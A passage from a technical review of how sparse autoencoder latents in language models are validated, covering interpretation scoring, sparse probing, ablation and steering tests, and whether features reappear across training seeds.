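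Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a penalty does no harm. OrtSAE's penalty is also riskier for rare features. It applies at full strength whether or not a latent is active, but reconstruction error can keep the latent close to the correct direction only when the feature occurs. OrtSAE's higher share of dead latents is consistent with this risk, although those latents may not have represented real features without the penalty either.

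The nearest-neighbor similarities suggest that strong penalties push features too far apart. Increasing the weight of C²R from 5 to 10 lowered the average similarity from 0.099 to 0.078, below the 0.09 expected for random directions. Combining C²R with OrtSAE lowered it to 0.066. The features in these dictionaries are spread more evenly than random directions, so the penalty has probably removed any tendency of related features to cluster. The prediction score also fell from 0.963 to 0.952 at a weight of 10, but the combined method showed no such drop. That score is therefore not a reliable way to detect the problem.

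Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions. They point out that more than 99% of latents remain alive, but both latents in the example above would also remain alive. They also checked whether rare first letters have more absorption and found no sign of it. However, they describe the SAE in that check only as BatchTopK, so the check may not have tested the penalty.

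An alternative is to allow overlap, as the Matching Pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does. It subtracts each chosen latent's contribution before choosing the next, so each latent must explain something the previous ones left over, but the dictionary can still contain similar directions. In tests by Cao and colleagues, this design reconstructed activations best, but allowing overlap brought back much of the redundancy, with more splitting and absorption than in TopK.

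Neither Korznikov and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested the objection directly by training on data with known features at small angles. Such an experiment would vary the angle and frequency of the features and compare how many each design recovers with and without the penalty. In a language model, researchers could start from an unpenalized dictionary, find pairs of latents with similar directions but different effects on the network, and check whether a penalized dictionary still has a separate latent for each.

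## How to test a single feature

To tell whether two similar latents stand for one feature or two, researchers have to test what each one represents. Bricken and colleagues did this in detail for a latent that responds to Arabic script, from a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a one-layer language model.

### The Arabic-script latent

A computer can recognize Arabic script from its character codes, so the researchers could label tokens without relying on anyone's impression of examples. They labeled each string $s$ with the log-likelihood ratio $\log\big(P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})/P(s)\big)$, which is positive when $s$ is more common in Arabic-script text than in text generally.

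"Towards Monosemanticity" first tests its Arabic-script latent for specificity, meaning how often the text is in Arabic script when the latent is active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent, about 620 times its usual share. This rules out the possibility that the latent responds equally to several unrelated things, as many neurons do.

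The 81% is an average over very different activation levels. The share of tokens in Arabic script is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Errors at weak activations matter less because weak activations change the network's output less. But Bricken and colleagues suggest that such errors can also mean that the latent's direction is at a slight angle to the real feature, as it would be if it included part of another feature.

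A latent can be highly specific and still miss many cases. Suppose the Arabic-script latent were active on 1,000 of every million tokens. About 810 of those would be in Arabic script, but a million tokens contain about 1,300 such tokens, so the latent would miss about 490. Bricken and colleagues therefore also examined sensitivity, or how often the latent is active when the text is in Arabic script. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the label was 0.74. False activations and missed cases both lower this correlation.

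Some of the misses were systematic. The latent did not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic-script latent activated exactly there. When the network's tokenizer split a character into two tokens, the main latent usually responded only to the second, and a different latent responded to the first. The main latent is therefore the largest of several that each detect part of Arabic script, and using it alone would miss what the others detect.

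These results could all hold even if the latent tracked a pattern in the text that the network doesn't use. To rule this out, the researchers set the latent to zero (ablation) and ran the rest of the network. The network then predicted Arabic-script tokens less well, especially where the latent had been more active, which shows that it uses the latent on Arabic text. They also gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence it would normally continue, and held the latent at its highest observed value (forced activation). The network instead generated text that matched the latent's description, so the latent can produce such text even when the input contains no Arabic.

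Two further checks concern where the latent comes from. The dictionary might simply have returned a neuron that already responded to Arabic. But the neuron whose activity was most similar responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. The latent might also be an accident of one training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second network on the same data from a different random seed, and its dictionary contained a latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. They repeated the analysis for three other latents, including one for base64, a way of writing binary data as text:

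| Latent | Correlation with the label | Correlation with its match in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

A latent can correlate poorly with a label because the label is inaccurate. The base64 label also included hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. The DNA label missed sequences with spaces, and the latent was right in nearly all the disagreements the researchers examined. They chose all four latents for being easy to check, so the results don't show how many latents would pass the test.

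### Automated interpretation scores

Most concepts, such as fantasy games, have no simple label like a script. To test latents for these, researchers use language models, following a method that Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run the network and the SAE on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
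2. Show a language model 40 short passages that activate the latent, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed.
3. Ask the model for a short description of what the passages have in common.
4. Give only the description to a second model, the scorer, and ask it to predict the latent's activity on other passages, half of which activate the latent.
5. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activity.

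The scorer's task depends on the method. In simulation, it predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, it decides whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent is active. A description that names the right word but not the right context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method. Detection and fuzzing each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

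A description can score well on a balanced test, where half the passages activate the latent, and still produce many false positives on ordinary text, where hardly any do. Suppose a scorer using the description correctly flags 90% of the activating passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is a good result on the balanced test. If only one passage in a thousand activates the latent, the scorer would wrongly flag about 55 passages for every one it flags correctly.

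A low score doesn't show that a latent is spurious either. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For latents like this one, they instead describe the effect on generated text and measure how much better the scorer can guess that description after reading the text. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones.

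Scores for a single latent are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, varying one part of the procedure at a time. It measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between latents, which would be 1 for a perfectly repeatable score. When only the random choice of example passages changed, this share was about zero for simulation and between 0.07 and 0.18 for detection. For both methods, the ten highest-scoring latents from two different draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

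Average scores were much steadier. On one of the two models tested, mean detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. Part of the instability may arise because many latents are of similar quality, so noise determines their ranking. Still, a single score from one draw is weak evidence about an individual latent, so researchers who depend on a particular latent should repeat the scoring with several draws.

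In tests of scoring methods by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. But van der Ben and colleagues found that rewording a description changed its fuzzing score considerably, while its detection score hardly changed.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Many tools for browsing latents show the passages with the highest activations first. For the Arabic-script latent, these would all be in Arabic script, so a user wouldn't see that only a quarter of the weakest activations are in that script. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several meanings seem to have just one when researchers examine only their strongest activations. Their human rater therefore judged samples from 11 evenly spaced activation levels, and samples from the higher levels fitted the descriptions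 better.

Descriptions written by language models have the same problem. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions based on a latent's strongest examples with descriptions based on examples from its whole activation range. The first kind was more concise and better at excluding passages that don't activate the latent, but it missed more of the passages that activate it weakly. If the test passages also come from the top of the range, the score won't reflect these misses. However, sampling from the whole range sometimes produced descriptions too broad to be useful.

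Even a full range of activating examples doesn't show the cases a latent misses, through absorption or otherwise. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for these without a description of the latent. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new ones activated the latent. They applied the test to a dictionary with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

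Of 1,347 latents with an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations do not explain these failures, since human raters who did not know where the passages came from judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

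The 6% figure may be too low for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the passage was shortened, which removed 79% of their sample and probably favored simpler latents. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider.

### Sparse probing and the best of many latents

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can start from labeled texts and search for the latent. This is sparse probing:

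1. Collect texts with and without the concept, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. For each latent, compute the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of training text.
3. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest differences and train a simple classifier on their activations.
4. Use the validation set to choose between settings, such as different values of $k$.
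5. Measure the classifier's performance once, on the test set.

Searching a large dictionary makes accidental successes likely. Imagine a dictionary of 73,728 latents, the width of the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained, in which every latent is a coin flip unrelated to the concept. With 100 examples, half of them positive, the chance that a given latent classifies at least 70 correctly is about 0.0000393. The expected number that do so is

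$$73{,}728 \times 0.0000393 \approx 2.9.$$

There is a 94% chance of at least one such latent, and a researcher who reports only the best one would seem to have found a moderately good detector. Smaller datasets make this worse. With 20 examples, about 95 coin-flip latents would reach 85% accuracy. Real latents don't activate on most texts, so fewer of them would reach high accuracy by chance, but reporting only the best one would still overstate its accuracy.

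Held-out data exposes these accidents because the new examples played no part in the choice. On 100 new examples, each of the three lucky latents would be right about half the time, and any given one would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of reaching 70% again. Researchers lose this protection if they compare many latents on the held-out data and keep the best one, because that data has then become part of the search.

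Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) followed these rules in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the top 16 or 128 latents. Five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, used the network's activations directly. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They did this first with only the ordinary methods and then with the SAE probes added.

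With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance was slightly lower when SAE probes were among the options. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training data were scarce or one class was rare. With deliberately wrong labels, ordinary logistic regression did at least as well on average as an SAE probe.

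An earlier Anthropic report found a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When they too could use the whole text, SAE probes beat them on 8.7% of datasets.

These results mean a latent is seldom the best available detector of a concept. They are weaker evidence that latents are spurious, because a classifier trained directly on the activations can combine many features. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that even the network's true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

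Held-out data can expose patterns that arose by chance in the sample, but not a misleading pattern that runs through the whole dataset. For example, one latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one). The latent was active mainly on periods and other punctuation, and the AI texts ended in a period more often in this dataset, as they would in a test set from the same source.

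Testing a latent on a different kind of data can show that its description is too broad. A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Its description should therefore have been "'living room' in English".

### Ablation, steering and RAVEL

Probing shows that a latent carries information about a concept, but the network might not use that information. Ablation and steering test this by changing the activation $x$:

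$$\text{ablation: } x' = x - z_i d_i \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } x' = x + c\,d_i$$

Here $c$ is a strength the researcher chooses. Both formulas leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so a change in the output comes from the latent and not from the SAE's inaccuracy.

Ablation can miss a real effect if a duplicate feature makes the same contribution. Steering can make a spurious feature look meaningful, because a strong enough push along almost any direction changes the output. For example, if the push makes the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, those words are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they move the model's predictions from its normal ones.

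Neither test establishes that a latent affects only the intended concept. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, designed a benchmark for this, based on things with several attributes. Paris, for example, has a continent, a country and a language. To test whether some latents represent the continent, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on a sentence about Tokyo and record the values of those latents.
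2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the latents' values with the ones from Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

The Cause score is the share of cases in which the intended attribute changes correctly, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. The replacement values come from a real input, so the test avoids pushing latents to values that never occur naturally.

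Huang and colleagues tested an SAE with 16,384 latents on Llama 2 7B, using a classifier to select the latents for each attribute. The SAE scored 48.6% on cities, people and other things that were not in the training data. Replacing the entire activation scored 40.5%, and the best supervised method scored 60.1%. The supervised method had learned directly from examples of successful replacements, which gave it a large advantage.

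The SAE's score is less impressive than its lead over full replacement suggests. An intervention that changes nothing would average 50%, with about 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, so the two scores should be reported separately. The SAE was also an early one, trained on a narrow collection of sentences. Some failures come from the network itself, since none of the supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language. A latent that changes both may represent them the same way the network does.

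### A causal audit of matched latents

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, from July 2026, tested whether latents with the right direction also have the right effect. Its toy model squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. The audit covered two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, a good one with $k = 4$ and a deliberately poor one with $k = 13$. For each feature, it took the latent with the most similar direction and measured three things:

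- how often the latent is active when the feature is present
- how much ablating it lowers that feature in the output, divided by the average change in the other features
- how much steering with it raises that feature, again relative to the others.

In the first run, the median ablation ratio was 169 for the good SAE and zero for the poor one. The zero comes from the 17 silent matches that Shi and colleagues cite, but most of those 17 were not close matches. Only about 11% of features had a match above 0.90 in SAEs with this setting, and 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match just as many. The finding therefore reflects poor matches more than good matches that have no effect.

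The second run controlled numerical rounding more strictly, so its results are fairer. In the poor SAE, 18 features had a match above 0.90, and 3 of the matching latents (17%) never activated for their feature. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 such latents (9%) never did. All five cases involved pairs of features at opposite ends of one axis, so the latents were still useful for steering.

Similarity also predicted the size of the effect less well in the poor SAE, the kind of dictionary that most needs checking. Among latents that activated, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of the ablation ratio was 0.47 in the poor SAE, compared with 0.86 in the good one.

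The audit also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, each with eight positive and eight negative prompts. The true concept directions were not available, so the audit used the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts instead and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching latent. One of the seven latents never activated for its concept, and the median ablation ratio was 1.6, meaning that removing a latent typically affected its own concept's words only 1.6 times as much as other concepts' words.

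One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could mean that the dictionary lacks separate latents for them, or that eight prompts are too few to find a concept's direction.

The sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is. One case in seven is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%, and the audit covers one layer of one small model. Its most useful lesson is that checking whether a latent is active when its concept is present would have been enough to find every silent match. This check takes one pass through the encoder.

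### Choosing latents for steering

A latent can detect a concept without steering the model toward it, or the reverse, so researchers who want to steer need to select latents by their effects. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each latent two scores, both based on the 20 words or word pieces that the latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are on this list. The output score measures how probable the top words on the list become when the researchers steer with the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

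In Gemma 2, latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. A layer 8 latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A layer 22 latent for hair had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair.

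Arad and colleagues then tested the output score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, with Gemma 2 9B. Higher values are better:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as first reported for AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

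Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the first row. Relative to their own repetition, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, while the averages for the other methods include those concepts. The result supports checking a latent's output before steering with it, but prompting the model still worked far better.

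*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives further evidence against choosing latents by activity alone. It found that the latents whose activity best predicts a behavior are often not the best for steering it. Latents whose directions were similar to a probe for the behavior tended to steer it about equally well, so the pieces of a split feature may be useful together.

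*Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly researchers must push each latent before the output responds. Depending on the layer, between 2.7% and 46% of latents produced no response at any strength tested, even though the selection had excluded latents with almost no effect at a reference strength. A failed steering test at one strength is therefore weak evidence that a latent does nothing.

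### Robustness to altered inputs

If a latent represents a concept, it should stay active when the wording changes but the meaning does not. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace one word in each text with a synonym, 50 times per text. Across five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3, only 66–73% of the most active latents remained among the most active after the change. However, none of the individual latents they tracked switched on or off.

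The two results are consistent if most of the latents that switch on or off are weakly active. Li and colleagues tracked the latents with the highest and lowest activations on each text, which are the least likely to cross the threshold. Harmless rewording is therefore a bigger problem for methods that compare whole lists of active latents than for detectors that use one strongly active latent. A latent that is only weakly active on its concept needs its own test with reworded examples.

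## Whether the same features return in a second training run

Researchers can also test a latent by training a second SAE on the same network and data from a different seed, the number that fixes the SAE's random starting weights. The second run should find the latent again if the latent reflects structure in the activations, but is unlikely to if the latent exists only because of the first run's starting weights. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data must give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

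### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run has no special relation to latent 12 in another. Researchers first have to decide which latents to compare. Suppose run A has the directions $a_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $a_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, and run B has the three coordinate axes. The cosine similarities are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
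| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nearest-neighbor matching pairs each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B. Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ pair with $b_1$, and at a threshold of 0.7 all three of run A's latents have a match. In the other direction, the best partner for $b_2$ has a similarity of only 0.6, so only two of run B's three latents have a match.

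One-to-one matching puts each latent in only one pair and maximizes the total similarity. The best pairing is $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$, for a total of 2.6. Two of the three pairs pass the threshold, whichever run comes first. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best pairing but can take hours for 65,536 latents.

Both methods work poorly if one run splits a feature that the other represents with a single latent. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proposes a softer matching for these cases. It weights each latent by its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then divides that weight among several partners, with a larger penalty for less similar ones. If three fragments account for 50%, 30% and 20% of a general latent's squared activation, the method divides the general latent's weight among them in those proportions, provided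 no other latents compete for it.

### How many latents two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Nearest-neighbor matching gave almost the same share.

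Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The overlap fell as the dictionary widened or $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose take the effect of $k$ as evidence that absorption isn't the main cause, since absorption becomes more common as $k$ decreases. On GPT-2, SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK's abrupt switching between latents makes it easier for training to settle in different local optima. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents, probably because they compared narrower ReLU dictionaries.

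### A reappearance rate for every latent

Comparing two runs gives only a yes or no for each latent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each latent returns. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens for each. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

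The average rate was about 0.75, and the distribution had a large peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. This is closer to three quarters of latents always returning and the rest never returning than to every latent returning three times out of four. About 52% of latents were stable, which here means a rate of at least 0.95, and about 10% were unstable, with a rate of at most 0.05. The other 38% were spread between those thresholds.

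Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the reconstruction to see how much they mattered. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Explained variance still fell only slightly, whereas removing the stable latents lowered it much more. Removing the stable latents also worsened GPT-2's predictions much more when the reconstruction replaced the layer's activations. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare property could matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active and still barely change them.

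Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. A typical description of an unstable latent was "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

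The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Reconstruction accuracy alone doesn't explain the differences in stability, though. In the last two rows, JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with a third as many unstable latents, although it used more active latents per token. With longer training, the unstable share in the main TopK setting fell, then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

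### How a plane can return without its axes

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of many ways to describe something that both runs found. Suppose two latents in the first run have the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and two in the second run have $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$, which are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. The point $(3, 1)$ has the code $(3, 1)$ in the first run and $(2.83, 1.41)$ in the second. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly, and both pairs of latents span the same plane, but no latent in one run has a similarity above 0.71 with any latent in the other.

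That is just enough to pass a threshold of 0.7, but with three axes the highest similarity can fall below it. The directions $(2/3, 2/3, -1/3)$, $(-1/3, 2/3, 2/3)$ and $(2/3, -1/3, 2/3)$ are perpendicular to each other and span the whole three-dimensional space. Their highest similarity with any coordinate axis is 0.67, so a comparison of latents would find no match between the two runs, even though their latents span the same space.

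Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable latents from different runs lie in a shared subspace. They took equal-sized groups of stable and unstable latents and measured the effective number of dimensions each group fills. Unstable latents filled 59–65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and stable latents about 80%. The main directions of the unstable group in one run also approximated the unstable group in other runs well. Part of this agreement is unavoidable because the shared subspace is large. Even a random subspace with 450 of the 768 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction.

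The explanation was also tested on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the true directions poorly, although the runs agreed on the plane much better than chance. Crowding real features into a plane is therefore enough to make latents unstable. This doesn't show that most unstable latents in GPT-2 have the same cause, because the region they share has hundreds of dimensions rather than two.

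### A dictionary built from stable latents

If stable latents carry most of the information, researchers can collect them from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions of their SAEs and dropped any direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 directions that had the highest reappearance rates and trained it on only about 2 million tokens.

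The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable latents. Its average automated interpretation score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, and its sparse probing score from 0.656 to 0.673. It scored slightly lower on two benchmarks that test the effect of removing latents. A dictionary built from the least reproducible directions did worse than one trained from random weights on the same number of tokens.

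The method requires several full training runs, although a modest number was enough. Even the short final training moved some latents toward directions that reappear less often across runs. Some rarely reappearing directions therefore seem to improve the training objective, which is evidence against treating them all as random artifacts.

### The case for measuring consistency

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Steering, ablation and published descriptions of latents are all less useful if the latents depend on the seed. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same recommendation.

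Their measure is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching, ignoring signs. For two dictionaries with $n$ latents each,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}) \rvert,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The name stands for pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. In the three-latent example, it is $2.6/3 \approx 0.87$.

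TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B, which Song and colleagues present as evidence that high consistency is achievable. These results conflict less with the 30% and 42% of Paulo and Belrose than they seem to, because an average can be high while many latents lack a match. In the Pythia comparison, about one pair in six had a similarity below 0.58. Agreement also depended on how often latents were active, averaging 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most frequent.

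The rankings of SAE types are harder to reconcile. Song and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty came last on Pythia, at 0.47, whereas Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found them more stable than TopK. Differences in training probably explain much of this. Many latents in Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs were dead or nearly dead, and their low similarity to their partners reduced the average. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. These results don't show that one activation function is generally more consistent than another.

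Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If two TopK SAEs reconstruct the data exactly, their dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, and the data contain a sufficiently rich set of sparse codes, the dictionaries must be identical apart from order and scale. For just 16 latents with three active at a time, the set used in the theorem has 940,800 members. Less data can be enough in practice, since TopK SAEs trained on 50,000 synthetic points of this kind matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. But SAEs for language models don't reconstruct exactly, and nobody can check whether the data contain a rich enough set of codes.

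### Penalizing large weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make runs agree by adding a term to the loss:

$$\lambda_w \big( \lVert W_{\text{enc}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2 \big).$$

Every decoder direction had a fixed length of one, so in practice the penalty acted only on the encoder. On layer 3 of Pythia 70M, the penalty raised the share of live latents common to three TopK runs from under 2% to about 35%, by Paulo and Belrose's strict definition.

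Much of this increase comes from a smaller denominator. At $k = 40$, the penalty left 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive. Thirty-five percent of 1,699 is about 600 latents, while 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of shared latents rose far less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary. A comparison with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents would settle this, but they didn't train one.

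The effect on steering is also uncertain. The success rate rose from 6.3% for the ordinary SAE to 13.0% for the penalized SAE, but these rates include only latents for which a language model could write a valid description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE met this condition, compared with 185 of 300 from the penalized SAE. If the other 115 had all failed, the penalized SAE's rate would have been 8.0%.

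Other SAEs for the same layer, trained without a penalty, agreed with each other much better. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$. In one of them, 64% of latents had a match above 0.7 in both of the others. This criterion was looser than Jedryszek and Crook's, but under 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's ordinary latents passed even a similar one. Training length may partly explain the difference. Excluding latents that matched in only one other run, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

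### Whether matched latents do the same thing

All these figures depend on the assumption that latents with similar directions represent the same feature. Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents are active on the same tokens. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidate in the other run had a correlation of at most 0.03. In these dictionaries, a match at 0.7 usually identified a latent with the same activity.

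Effects on the network are a stricter test. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, worked with DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. The test has three steps:

1. Remove a latent's contribution from a layer and record how the network's output changes.
2. Do the same with the matching latent from an SAE with another seed.
3. Count the pair as passing if the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first change.

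Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the width. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed. In the 12% setting, 208 of 512 pairs failed despite encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7. A stricter rule, which required a decoder similarity of 0.96 and an encoder similarity of 0.71, correctly predicted whether a pair would pass for at least 96% of pairs in every setting. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore too lenient if researchers want to exchange one run's latent for another's. But the low pass rate may not be typical, because the SAEs trained on only 4,000 images and, in the 12% setting, an average of 552 of their 6,144 latents were active at once.

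### Unstable latents that describe something real

A second run can miss a real feature because the dictionary is too small. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 rare features that are equally useful for reconstruction, and the dictionary has 500 latents available for them. If each run learns a random 500 of these features, a feature learned in one run has a 50% chance of being learned in the next, even though every latent matches a real feature.

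There is some evidence that a latent in a language model can be interpretable even if it doesn't return in a second training run. Paulo and Belrose found a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, but the latent paired with it in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. They picked this example for its high score, and unmatched latents scored lower on average than matched ones, but a significant number of them had good descriptions.

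Too many latents can also lower agreement between runs. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 known features. On average, the best latent for each feature had a similarity of 0.95 to it, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. They attribute the gap to features that several latents can represent almost equally well, so that different runs end up with different ones. The first number also covers only the 80 best latents, while the second covers all 160. The low agreement in this experiment therefore reflects the surplus latents more than the best ones.

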